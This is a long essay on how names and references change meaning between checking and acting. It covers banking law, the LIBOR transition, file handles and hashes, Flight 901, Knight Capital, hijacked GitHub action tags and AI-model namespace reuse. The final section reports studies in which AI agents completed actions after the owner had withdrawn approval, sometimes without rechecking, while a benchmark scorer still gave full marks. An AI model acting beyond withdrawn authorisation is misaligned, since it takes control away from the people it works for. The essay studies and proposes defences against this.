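In New York's version, set out in *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (New York State Senate, 2025), the payee's bank may rely on the number if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people, and it has no duty to check. If it does know, or if it pays the person named, the payment is valid only if the recipient was entitled to it from the sender.

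A sender that is itself a bank must then pay for the order. An ordinary customer can refuse to pay if the money went to somebody who had no right to it, unless the customer's bank proves that the customer had been warned beforehand that banks may go by the number alone. A signed warning is enough proof. Whoever bears the loss can try to recover the money from the person who received it.

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received emails that appeared to come from Olympic, giving details of a new bank account. The emails came from a domain ending in ".net", although Olympic's ended in ".com", and the account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was in Ohio. Studco didn't verify the change and sent four payments totalling $558,868.71. The fraudsters had hired the account's holder, Lesa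 Taylor, for what she apparently believed was work for estate agents. Nobody identified the fraudsters or recovered the money, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

Studco sued the credit union, 1st Advantage, whose software had warned that the payee's name did not contain "Taylor". But the software produced hundreds or thousands of these warnings a day, some for just a missing initial, and nobody read them. The trial judge held that a bank with reasonable procedures would have noticed the mismatch, and ordered 1st Advantage to repay Studco. Niemeyer (2025), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, reversed. The statute protects a bank that does not actually know about a mismatch, and a warning that no human has read does not give it that knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2025 (ABA Banking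 Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025).

Niemeyer gave two reasons for leaving the loss with Studco. The American system for these transfers handles more than 33 billion of them a year, and it would slow drastically if employees had to investigate every missing initial. Studco had also dealt with the fraudsters and supplied the account number, so it could have avoided the loss by checking whose number it was.

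Judge Wynn agreed with the result but was less sure about what the credit union knew. An alert about attempted overseas transfers had led it to investigate Taylor's account on October 25, before the last two payments arrived. An employee who glanced at the stored warnings during that investigation would have seen the mismatch. Wynn still ruled against Studco because he read the Code as allowing a sender to claim a refund only from the bank it had paid directly, JPMorgan Chase.

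Studco was deceived about which account was Olympic's, and the account itself never changed. But the bank would have faced the same choice, under the same rule, if a real account had passed to a new owner.

The argument from the cost of checking has weakened. The European Central Bank says that since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name before a transfer. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account, and the payer sees the answer. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), a near miss such as a misspelling comes back as a "close match", along with the name on the account. The warning therefore reaches the one person who knows who the payee is supposed to be. With this check, Studco would probably have seen "no match".

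### A benchmark with a new formula

LIBOR was an average of the rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on a wide range of loans and other contracts, many of which still had years to run when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was winding it down. The FCA had the power to keep a benchmark going under a new method of calculation after it had stopped being representative of its market.

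This raised the question of whether "LIBOR" in an old contract meant the new figure. A borrower who disliked the new figure could have argued that the contract meant the old average, which no longer existed. The *Critical Benchmarks (References and Administrators' Liability) Act 2021* settled the question before the courts had to. Where the FCA has designated a benchmark for this treatment, a contract that names it refers to the benchmark "in the form it exists at any given time", in the words of the Act's explanatory notes. This applies whatever the parties had in mind when they signed.

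Suppose a firm borrowed £1 million at LIBOR plus 2%. If the old method would have given 0.9% and the new one gives 1%, the firm pays £30,000 a year in interest instead of £29,000. If the new figure is lower, the lender receives less. The Act therefore leaves the loss with whichever side the new formula hurts. The overview of the Act gives legal certainty as the reason. Neither party caused the change or could have prevented it, and keeping the old referent would have tied the contract to a number nobody would publish.

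The rule covers only benchmarks that the FCA has designated. An administrator that quietly changed a formula on its own initiative could not use the Act to claim that every contract had to adopt the new formula.

### What carries over to an agent

These rules don't consistently favor the old referent or the new one. The ban in Houston Heights continued to cover the same area, but a mobile number's "called party" became its new subscriber, and "LIBOR" came to mean a new figure. Section 4A-207 determines which of two expressions controls, regardless of which is older.

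In both the Texas and *Soppet* rulings, though, consent did not transfer with a label. People in Houston Heights had agreed to join Houston but not to open bars, and the new phone subscribers had not agreed to anything. The same reasoning applies to the scratch disk. Whoever put the customer records on disk B may never have agreed to let a nightly job erase them, and the administrator's renaming does not count as agreement. The agent can reach this conclusion without deciding what the manager meant by "scratch".

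The payment and benchmark rules carry over less well. They exist so that many strangers can predict what a text will do, and they accept some bad results in exchange. 1st Advantage had no contract with Studco, whereas the manager's agent works for her. If the agent erased disk B and then explained that it was entitled to rely on the name, that might be a good defense to a lawsuit, but it wouldn't help her. Rules about loss divide it between two parties, but here the manager would bear nearly all of it under any rule, unless she had a claim against the software's developer.

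The actual-knowledge rule would be especially bad for an agent to copy. A bank that reads its warnings becomes liable for what they reveal, so the rule gives it a reason to leave them unread. An agent should have a reason to read them. 1st Advantage had too many warnings to read, and an agent carrying out thousands of orders a day could too. But the manager's agent erases one disk a night, and a warning that the name has moved to a different disk since yesterday is much rarer and more serious than one about a missing initial.

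Courts also try to read a text as its ordinary readers would, because it binds people who have never met its authors. An agent with a single principal has less reason to do this. If the manager has told it privately that by "scratch" she always means disk A, it should follow her usage, even if everyone else in the office would take the word to mean disk B. The agent can also ask her what she means, whereas a court can't ask the Illinois legislature of 1887.

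## Failures in automated systems that act by name

Software usually works out what a name refers to in a fraction of a second, by looking it up wherever its programmers specified, whereas a judge may spend months deciding what an old text refers to. Unless someone has also written a check on the result, the software acts on whatever the lookup returns.

To find the file "/office/scratch/list.txt", the operating system looks in the top folder for an entry called "office", opens the folder it leads to, looks there for "scratch", and then looks in that folder for "list.txt". Each folder is a context in Saltzer's sense, so even this short path depends on three bindings, and changing any one of them can make it lead to a different file. An administrator who renames the scratch folder and gives its old name to a new folder changes the referent of every path that runs through "/office/scratch".

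Other programs record what each name refers to in a separate table. Tools for managing rented servers, for example, often keep a file that matches each name in a project to an actual server. If somebody replaces that file with another project's, an order to remove "everything in this project" will remove the other project's servers, even though neither the order nor the tool is faulty.

### Paths, handles, tags and hashes

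When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle, a number that stays linked to that file until the program closes it. Suppose a program opens list.txt, and then somebody renames the file and saves a different one under the old name. If the program keeps using its handle, it reads the original file, because a handle is bound early. If it looks up the path again, it reads the new file, because a path is bound late.

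The handle protects the program from other people's renaming, but the program's owner doesn't always want that protection. Many administrators rename a server's log file every midnight and start an empty one under the old name. A program still using the old handle keeps writing to yesterday's log, and today's stays empty until somebody makes the program reopen the file.

A handle also fixes only which file the program uses. Another program can still overwrite the file's contents, just as somebody can store the payroll on disk A without changing the disk's name. To specify the contents, programmers use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from them. A common method, SHA-256, gives one of 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints (about 10⁷⁷), and changing a single letter of the contents gives a completely different one. If the person who wrote the instruction recorded the intended file's fingerprint, the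 computer can refuse to run a downloaded file whose fingerprint doesn't match.

The alternative is to ask for a program by its version tag, a label such as "v2" that the program's maintainers attach to one saved version and can later move to another. Many maintainers move the tag whenever they make a small repair, so that everyone who asks for "v2" gets the repair automatically. Saltzer's programmer wanted the same convenience for the statistics package.

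Pinning a program means specifying it by a hash instead of a tag. A pinned program stays as it was, including its faults. If the maintainers fix a security hole, each user who pinned the old version has to learn of the fix and change the hash by hand. Pinning also doesn't cover anything the program looks up by name while running.

| Reference | What it picks out | What it protects against | What it costs |
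|---|---|---|---|
| File path | whatever file has that name now | using an outdated file | follows a mistaken or hostile replacement |
| Open handle | the file the program opened | renaming and replacement | misses the new file, and doesn't fix the contents |
| Version tag | whichever version has the label now | known faults, once the maintainers move the tag | follows the tag wherever anybody moves it |
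| Content hash | one exact set of contents | any change to the contents | misses repairs until somebody changes the hash |

### Checking one thing and using another

An agent can carefully check what a name refers to and still act on the wrong thing. Suppose that at 2:00:00 the manager's agent looks up "scratch", finds disk A and confirms that it holds only temporary files. At 2:00:01 an administrator gives the name to disk B. At 2:00:02 the agent runs the command "erase scratch", which looks the name up again and erases disk B.

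Programmers call this a race between the time of check and the time of use, because the result depends on who gets there first. The risk grows with the gap. If the name moves at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that it moves during a gap of *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/30).

The chance that a name moves during the gap is less than one in a million for a gap of two seconds, but 3.3% for a gap of one day. Shortening the gap therefore helps a lot against accidents, but less against an intruder, who doesn't move names at random.

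The usual remedy is to look the name up once and use the same handle to check and erase the disk, so that renaming no longer makes a difference. But somebody could still save the payroll on disk A during those two seconds, so the agent also needs either a lock that stops other people writing to the disk or a command that erases the disk only if nothing on it has changed since the check. A lock makes everyone else wait, and a program that crashes in the middle of the job may leave the disk locked.

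### A correction that nobody passed on

People can leave much longer gaps between checking and acting. On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip, flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had moved the flight's destination a few hours before take-off, after the captain had plotted the route.

The destination was a waypoint, a named position on the route, called "McMurdo". The airline's computer stored its latitude and longitude and printed them on the flight plan, and the crew typed them into the aircraft's navigation system. The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) includes the chief navigator's account that in 1978 he typed a longitude of 164°48′ east instead of 166°48′ and missed the error when he checked the screen. This put the waypoint about 25 miles too far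 west. Aircraft following it flew down McMurdo Sound, over flat ice and close to the route that military pilots used, while the correct longitude took them over an active volcano more than 12,000 feet high. Some of the lawyers at the inquiry suspected that the navigator had entered the wrong figure deliberately because it gave a better route.

The wrong figure stayed in the computer for 14 months. Two weeks before the crash, another captain noticed that the waypoint was 27 miles from the navigation beacon at McMurdo, and suggested telling crews about the distance. The airline instead moved the waypoint to the beacon, at 166°58′, about six hours before flight 901 left.

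Captain Collins had attended his briefing 19 days earlier and had plotted the track on his own maps the night before the flight. Nobody told him about the change. The new longitude was on the flight plan he received that morning, but he would have had to compare it with the old one to notice the difference. Believing that the aircraft would fly down the Sound, he descended to 1,500 feet to get below the cloud and switched the automatic steering back on. The white slope ahead blended into the white cloud above it, so the crew could not see that the ground was rising.

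The American air traffic controllers at McMurdo had no warning either. Earlier flight plans had included the waypoint's coordinates. The controllers had plotted the first set that season and assumed that later ones would be the same. The plan for flight 901 listed the waypoint only as "McMurdo". If it had included the new coordinates, the controllers would have recognised the position of their own beacon. The airline's witnesses blamed the omission on a mistyped symbol.

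Two official inquiries disagreed about the cause. In his 1980 report, Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, attributed the crash to the captain's decision to descend below the minimum safe height and found no evidence that the error in the earlier flight plan had misled the crew, according to erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*. He criticised the captain for flying low while unsure of his position, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The Royal Commission, under the judge Peter Mahon, found that no error by the crew contributed to the disaster. Mahon listed ten circumstances that all had to coincide, but considered the dominant cause to be the airline's "changing the computer track of the aircraft without telling the aircrew".

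Mahon accepted that the aircraft would have missed the mountain if it had stayed at 16,000 feet. But the airline's pilots had regularly flown much lower in clear weather, and the airline had distributed nearly a million copies of an article describing one of these flights. His best argument is that a captain who didn't know where he was would hardly have told the aircraft to steer itself back to its programmed track, whereas one who had plotted that track down the middle of the Sound had every reason to. This seems right, and it makes the case more worrying, because advice to stop and ask when in doubt would not have helped a crew that was sure of its position.

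Mahon also disbelieved the airline staff who said they had thought they were moving the waypoint only 2.1 miles, and he accused witnesses of a planned deception. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, later ruled that he had made this accusation without giving them a fair chance to answer it. What the staff believed is therefore still uncertain, but nobody disputes that the waypoint moved 27 miles or that the crew didn't know.

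On the airline's account, moving the waypoint roughly corrected an old mistake. Late binding is supposed to help in such cases, because the next person to look up the name gets the right position. But the crew had checked their route against the mistaken position, which happened to be safer, so the correction made their check worthless. Mahon thought that if Collins had even suspected a change, he would not have taken off until somebody had plotted the new track on a map showing the mountains. The airline would have needed a rule that any change to a waypoint cancels earlier checks of the route, with written notice to whoever made them. Its staff had passed on the order to move the waypoint by word of mouth, and the Commission found no record of the reason.

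### One flag with two meanings

At Air New Zealand, one computer held the waypoint's official position, but a large system may look up the same expression in several places, and the results may differ.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It had written software to take part in a new New York Stock Exchange trading programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. Each order could include a flag, a setting that is either on or off. Under the new software, "on" meant that the order was for the new programme. Knight had previously used the same flag to switch on a trading function called Power Peg. It had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers.

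The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, describes the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers that sent out orders, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened, the flag switched on Power Peg on that server, while the other seven handled the flag correctly.

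Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares elsewhere in the program and hadn't retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, and in 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

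Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had the Power Peg code, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag on, so the seven servers began doing what the eighth had been doing. When a new binding seems to be causing trouble, going back to the old one is safe only if people have also stopped sending instructions that use the new meaning.

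Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. As with the unread warnings at Studco's credit union, the software had detected a problem, but nobody had arranged for a person to act on it.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). According to the SEC, a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the incident. A second check takes little effort, but it only catches a missed server, and a reused name is dangerous for as long as any running code still uses its old meaning. Giving the new programme a flag that had never meant anything else, a unique identifier in Saltzer's sense, would have protected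 Knight even if the technician had still missed a server, since the old code on the eighth server would presumably have ignored a flag it had no instructions for.

### Names that somebody else took over

On 14 and 15 March 2025, an attacker deliberately changed what a name referred to, unlike in the Knight and Air New Zealand cases, where nobody was trying to cause harm.

Many projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, use "actions", small programs that run automatically when somebody changes the code. One popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that have changed. A project's instructions might name version 45 of it. According to *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker moved the tags (version labels) for versions 1 to 45.0.7 so that they all pointed to the same malicious code. Projects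 whose instructions named any of those versions then ran that code, though nobody had edited the instructions.

The code exposed secrets such as passwords and access keys in the projects' logs. The maintainers fixed the problem in version 46.0.1, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025). The incident affected more than 23,000 projects, according to the security company Fluid Attacks' database entry *CVE-2025-30066*, but this figure doesn't show how many of them leaked a usable secret.

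Choosing an old, trusted version number was no protection, because the attacker had moved the old tags too. A project that had pinned a hash before 14 March would have kept running the same code. But a project that pinned the hash of the malicious code on 15 March would have kept running that code even after the maintainers corrected the tags, because a hash guarantees that the code is unchanged but not that it is safe.

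An attacker can take over a name without breaking into anything if its owner gives it up. Developers publish AI models on the website Hugging Face under a two-part name, the author's followed by the model's. When an author deletes their account, somebody else can register the same name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were still offering models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names and published their own models under them. Both services then ran the new models in place of the originals, which gave the researchers access to the computers that ran them. They removed the harmful part of the models afterwards.

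This was a demonstration, and Saraf and Balassiano don't report any criminal doing the same. But they found thousands of software projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

How easily a developer would notice the change depends on why the original model disappeared. If the author deletes the account, software that requests the model at first stops with an error. But the author may first transfer the model to a new owner, perhaps because another company has bought the business. Hugging Face then redirects requests to the model's new name, so existing software keeps working. If the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model, without the developer ever seeing an error. The redirect is helpful, but it also removes the error that would have prompted developers to update their instructions.

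Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors no longer exist and blocks them. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend pinning, or keeping a private copy. Pinning works well here because the stranger's model doesn't contain the version with the recorded hash, so the request should fail instead of returning the wrong model. A simpler fix would be to never let anyone reuse a deleted author's name. Google already follows this rule for email addresses, although Yahoo and Microsoft let new customers take the addresses of accounts they closed for inactivity. Names for AI models are not scarce, so reusing them seems to have no benefit that would justify the risk.

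### Coordinates on moving ground

Latitude and longitude can have the same problem as names. They identify a place only together with a datum, the reference system that links coordinates to points on the ground, and countries change their datums.

Australia's tectonic plate moves roughly north-east by about 7 centimetres a year. The country's older datum, GDA94, gives each place the coordinates it had at the start of 1994, so a fence post keeps the same coordinates as the continent moves. This was convenient for maps, but satellite positioning uses a global system that doesn't move with Australia, so the difference between the two sets of coordinates slowly grew. Australia's surveying authorities introduced a new datum, GDA2020, based on where places would be at the start of 2020, about 1.8 metres from their 1994 positions.

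Suppose a farmer stored the route for a driverless tractor in GDA94, and a software update makes the tractor read all coordinates as GDA2020. The figures haven't changed, but each now refers to a point about 1.8 metres south-west of the old one. A hiker wouldn't notice the difference, but the tractor could run over a row of crops. A digger working from old coordinates could hit a pipe it was supposed to miss.

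The authorities made this change openly and for a good reason, and a routine calculation converts old coordinates to the new datum. But nobody can tell from the numbers alone which datum they belong to, so somebody may convert them twice, which puts the tractor 1.8 metres off in the opposite direction. To prevent this, the farmer needs to store the name of the datum with the coordinates.

If an agent is to keep the old referent, the same fence post, it must use the post's new coordinates after the update. If it keeps the old figures because the farmer wrote them down, it will send the tractor to a different place.

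### How often a change does harm

Most of these cases are on record because something went wrong. Harmless changes seldom lead to an inquiry, so case reports can't show how common they are. On Flight 901's route, "McMurdo" first meant the landing strip there. The airline moved the waypoint to a nearby radio beacon in October 1977, into the Sound in 1978, apparently by mistake, and again in 1979. The word's referent changed three times in under three years, but only the last change led to deaths. We know about the first two because the Royal Commission was investigating the last one.

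Even the last change might have had little effect in better weather. Mahon imagined the cloud parting for a moment, the crew seeing the mountain and the aircraft climbing safely away. He expected there would still have been a public inquiry, but the pilots could have produced their maps and explained what they had believed. On a completely clear day they would probably have seen Erebus from far off and flown round it.

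The missing number matters to anyone who has to choose between fixing a reference and looking it up. Suppose a fraction *p* of changes are harmful and cost *H* each, and the rest are repairs worth 1 each. Following every change is better than following none when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × *H*, which means *H* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If one change in a hundred is harmful, following the name is better on average as long as the average harmful change does less than 99 times as much harm as a repair does good. If one in ten thousand is harmful, the limit is 9,999 times. Knight Capital and flight 901 show that the harm, *H*, can be enormous, but they provide almost no evidence about *p*, the probability that a change is harmful. A programmer who pinned everything after reading about tj-actions might be making a mistake, because nobody writes an incident report when a moved tag delivers a repair on time.

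Many websites have a standing instruction to text login codes to a customer's phone number. If the phone company reassigns the number, the codes go to the new subscriber. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, examined 259 numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to new subscribers. Of these, 171 (66%) were still linked to an account on at least one of six large websites, including Amazon and PayPal, and 100 (39%) were linked to login details that had leaked online. Overall, 215 (83%) were recycled and open to at least one of the three kinds of misuse they tested for.

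These percentages don't apply to every available number, because the researchers chose blocks of numbers that looked recycled. According to Princeton University's website for the study, they tested this method by looking up the numbers on websites that sell personal information. They found records for 171 of the 259 numbers in their main sample, but for only 97 (37%) of another 259 from blocks that might never have been in use. Also, a number that is open to misuse may go to someone who never misuses it.

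Lee and Narayanan also obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored them for a week. Nearly 10% received private or security-related calls or texts meant for a previous owner. They counted conservatively and expected the true share to be much higher, since a week is a short time. In an earlier survey they cite, 72 of 195 people reported bad experiences with recycled numbers. One journalist who changed her number received a stranger's blood test results.

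Phone companies can't retire every old number because the supply of ten-digit numbers is limited. American rules require them to wait at least 45 days before reassigning one. The delay gives callers time to find out that a number is no longer in use, but a website that doesn't text the customer during those weeks won't find out. When the researchers phoned to ask how long the wait was, they got seven different answers from 13 calls to T-Mobile and eight from 13 calls to Verizon. After seeing the study, both companies added reminders to their support pages that customers should update their accounts when they change numbers. Customers still have to remember every website that has their old number. The websites have a list of the numbers they text and could occasionally ask customers whether theirs is still correct.

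## AI agents whose approved actions change meaning before they run

AI agents often need a person's approval before they take a serious action. The person approves a description on a screen, and software carries out the action a second or a day later. In the meantime, whatever the description refers to can change.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. A program called the host runs the agent and gives the model a list of tools with their names, descriptions and possible inputs. The model replies with a call made up of a tool's name and arguments, such as "create_repository" and "project-x". The host may show the call to the user and wait for approval. It then picks a running copy of the tool and sends it the call.

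Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call contains only the tool's name and the arguments, not which release of the tool the model had read about. The host can therefore send the call to a different release without the model or the user seeing any difference.

A referent can change in several places. A file name in the arguments can come to refer to a different file. The user can withdraw approval, or an administrator can tighten the rules, after the agent last checked. The approved action itself can also change while it waits to run. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agent software saves an approved action and rebuilds it later, perhaps by reloading a workflow or looking the action up in a database. If somebody has altered the stored copy, the software may run a different action under the old approval.

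Checking the rebuilt action helps only if the software then runs the copy it checked. Zhu and colleagues describe software that checks a saved workflow and then reads the file again before running it. The file can change between the two reads, just as a disk's name can come to refer to a different disk between two lookups.

### The same call under two releases

GitHub stores projects in repositories, which can be private or public. It publishes a tool that lets agents create repositories. A call that gives only a name creates a public repository in release 1.3.0 of the tool and a private one in release 1.4.0.

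A model given the description for 1.4 can correctly omit the setting when creating a private repository. If the operators go back to 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval, the call will publish the project. Kim and Kang confirmed this by sending the call to both official releases, with a local program in place of GitHub to record the resulting requests. When the call explicitly set the repository to private, both releases requested a private one.

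Kim and Kang call this failure schema-epoch drift. A schema epoch is the description the model received, together with the program and settings behind it. Drift happens when a call formed under one epoch runs under another that gives the same words a different effect. Knight Capital's flag is an older example, since it had a different effect on the eighth server than on the other seven.

Telling models to spell out every setting would prevent the accident with the repository, but not all such accidents. DBHub, a tool for querying databases, had the same description in two releases, but the older release let a certain call change a database in read-only mode and the newer one rejected the call. Even a careful reading of the description wouldn't have warned a model about this difference.

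Kim and Kang also tested the whole path with a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a made-up tool. According to the tool's description, a call that named no recipient would go to a safe default, and the model left the recipient out. While the call waited for permission, the default changed and the tool sent a notice that its listing had changed. The host kept the old arguments, and all 12 calls held this way had the new effect. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls had the effect the model intended. Two more runs, under strict settings, stopped without doing anything.

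These tests show that the failure can happen with official software and a capable model. Kim and Kang arranged the timing themselves, so the tests don't measure how often an operator changes a release while a call is waiting.

### A set of interpreters that can only shrink

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, settles which releases may carry out a call at the moment the model forms it. They call a release with its settings an interpreter. The permitted set contains the interpreter whose description the model read and at most one named successor. People can remove an interpreter from the set later, but nobody can add one. Let *A*(*t*) be the permitted set at time *t*, with the model forming the call at time 0. Then for any later time *u*,

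*A*(*u*) ⊆ *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(0),

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

A successor is permitted only if it keeps the effect of this particular call within what the user approved. A program checks this from the successor's source code. If the user approved a private repository called project-x, release 1.3 fails the check when the call omits the privacy setting and passes when the call explicitly sets the repository to private. Even a permitted successor must wait until the original release has retired and finished its outstanding work. Briefly losing contact with the original isn't enough, because it may already have carried out the call.

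Kim and Kang compared this method with three simpler policies after retiring release 1.4 and leaving only 1.3 to replace it. Three waiting calls explicitly set the repository to private, and three omitted the setting.

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the setting completed | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to 1.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
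| Refuse 1.3 for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Blanket approval of 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Exact pinning was safe but stopped three harmless calls. Blanket approval allowed those calls, but also the three that had changed meaning. The new method separated the two groups, but it takes more preparation because somebody has to write and review a profile of each tool, specifying what the program should look for in the source code. Four profiles worked unaltered on 29 of 32 official releases. The other three releases had a different structure, so the program passed them to a person.

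The ban on adding interpreters can look pointless because it can block a safe release. In another test, a certificate established that release 1.5 was safe for a certain call. When the certificate existed before the model formed the call, 1.5 carried out the call in all three trials. When the certificate arrived afterwards, the system refused to use 1.5 for the waiting call in all three trials. It accepted an identical new call, although 1.5 was just as safe for the old one.

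The ban makes more sense as a limit on the people who run the system. If they could add interpreters after the user had approved a call, they could extend her approval without asking her. Kim and Kang accept that a user might instead agree in advance to any future release that keeps the call's effects within stated limits. That approval would be *de dicto*, covering any release that fits the limits, while their own rule treats approval as *de re*, covering particular programs. *De dicto* approval suits a user who cares only about the result, but she has to state the limits completely. If she says only that the repository must be private, a new release could share it with everyone in the company and still meet that limit.

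### Approvals that never fitted the action

An agent can also do something nobody approved when nothing changes after approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are public notices of faults, from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The developers had fixed all the faults. In every case, the product acted outside the scope of an approval or an operator's policy.

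In five of the 17, something changed between approval and execution. If a user approved a command that ran a script, OpenClaw would still run the script after someone had rewritten it. OpenClaw could also run a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In Cursor, an approved tool server entry stayed approved after someone edited the command in it.

In the other 12, nothing needed to change. Cursor showed users a command without all of its arguments, so they approved less than the program ran. An OpenClaw approval for a command in one folder also worked in other folders. Claude Code let a user approve a plugin at one exact version, identified by a hash, but could then install the latest code from a branch that had the hash as its name. A branch is a line of development whose contents keep changing. Pinning the version did not protect the user because the software treated the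 hash as a name to look up.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split between 12 and five is weak evidence about agents in general. It does show the limits of comparing the earlier referent with the later one, because an agent that checked only for changes since the approval would have missed all 12.

Some widely used toolkits run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the state of whatever the call will affect. Santos-Grueiro reports this for LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each approval to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which should catch a changed file name but could miss a file rewritten under the same name.

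### Whether agents notice a change

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the check-to-use race in AI agents. Its test set, TOCTOU-Bench (short for "time of check to time of use"), contains 66 tasks in settings such as banking and travel. Lilienthal and Hong judged that 56 of them left room for something to change between a check and the action that relied on it.

The study tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans. The second monitored for pairs of tool calls in which the later call relied on the earlier one, and the third fused such pairs into a single tool. Together they cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs in 66. Fusing was the most useful, since the average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 with all three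 defences in place. The monitor caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences, because it had information about what the tools did but not about what the user was trying to do. GPT-4o is now a very old model, and the study counted opportunities for harm rather than actual harm.

Santos-Grueiro ran a more direct test on five newer models. The agents had 18 tasks that required lasting changes on small services, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions allowed these actions only while the owner's approval stood and the conditions under which the owner had given it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal of this. In others it received a factual notice with the result of its preparations, or had a tool for checking the current status. With two changes by the owner tested per task, each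 model had 36 runs of each kind.

The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make.

| Model | Silent change | Announced change | Status on request | Runs in which it asked after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
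| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 107 of its 288 runs as possible cyber misuse. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

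The figures for silent changes overstate the agents' carelessness. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to discover what had changed, so it could finish the task only by acting without authority. In the other 14, it could have found the change by checking again with its ordinary tools. GPT still went ahead without authority in eight of those 14 runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in six of the 11 that its provider let through.

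Announcing the change nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. Qwen's 15 failures were partly due to timing. In 12 of them, it sent the action together with its preparations, before a notice could reach it.

The results with the status tool are more worrying. GPT checked it in almost every run and rarely made an unauthorised change. Sonnet never ignored a notice, so it could evidently apply the rule, but it checked the tool in only a third of its runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. Fable failed in 17 runs but skipped the check in only 14, so in at least three runs it checked and still made the change, perhaps before checking.

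A developer who judges agents by whether they finish their tasks may miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, added a permission that the owner could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change to the database. Every model except Qwen made the change anyway in all three of its runs, and the test's scorer gave each of those runs full marks. The scorer checks only the final state of the database, so it can't distinguish an authorised change from an unauthorised one.

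### One complete and current justification

If a change can come after the agent's last look, good habits in the agent can't be the whole answer. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the final check in the service that makes the change. Under the rule, which he calls commit-time authorisation, the service goes ahead only if at least one complete and current justification covers the exact effect at the moment it happens. A complete justification has up to five parts:

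- a live approval that names the whole effect
- the facts on which the approval depended, which must still be true
- any earlier steps, which must be finished
- a match between the request and the effect that the approval names
- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled.

The first and fourth are compulsory. Whoever writes the policy for an action decides which of the others it needs.

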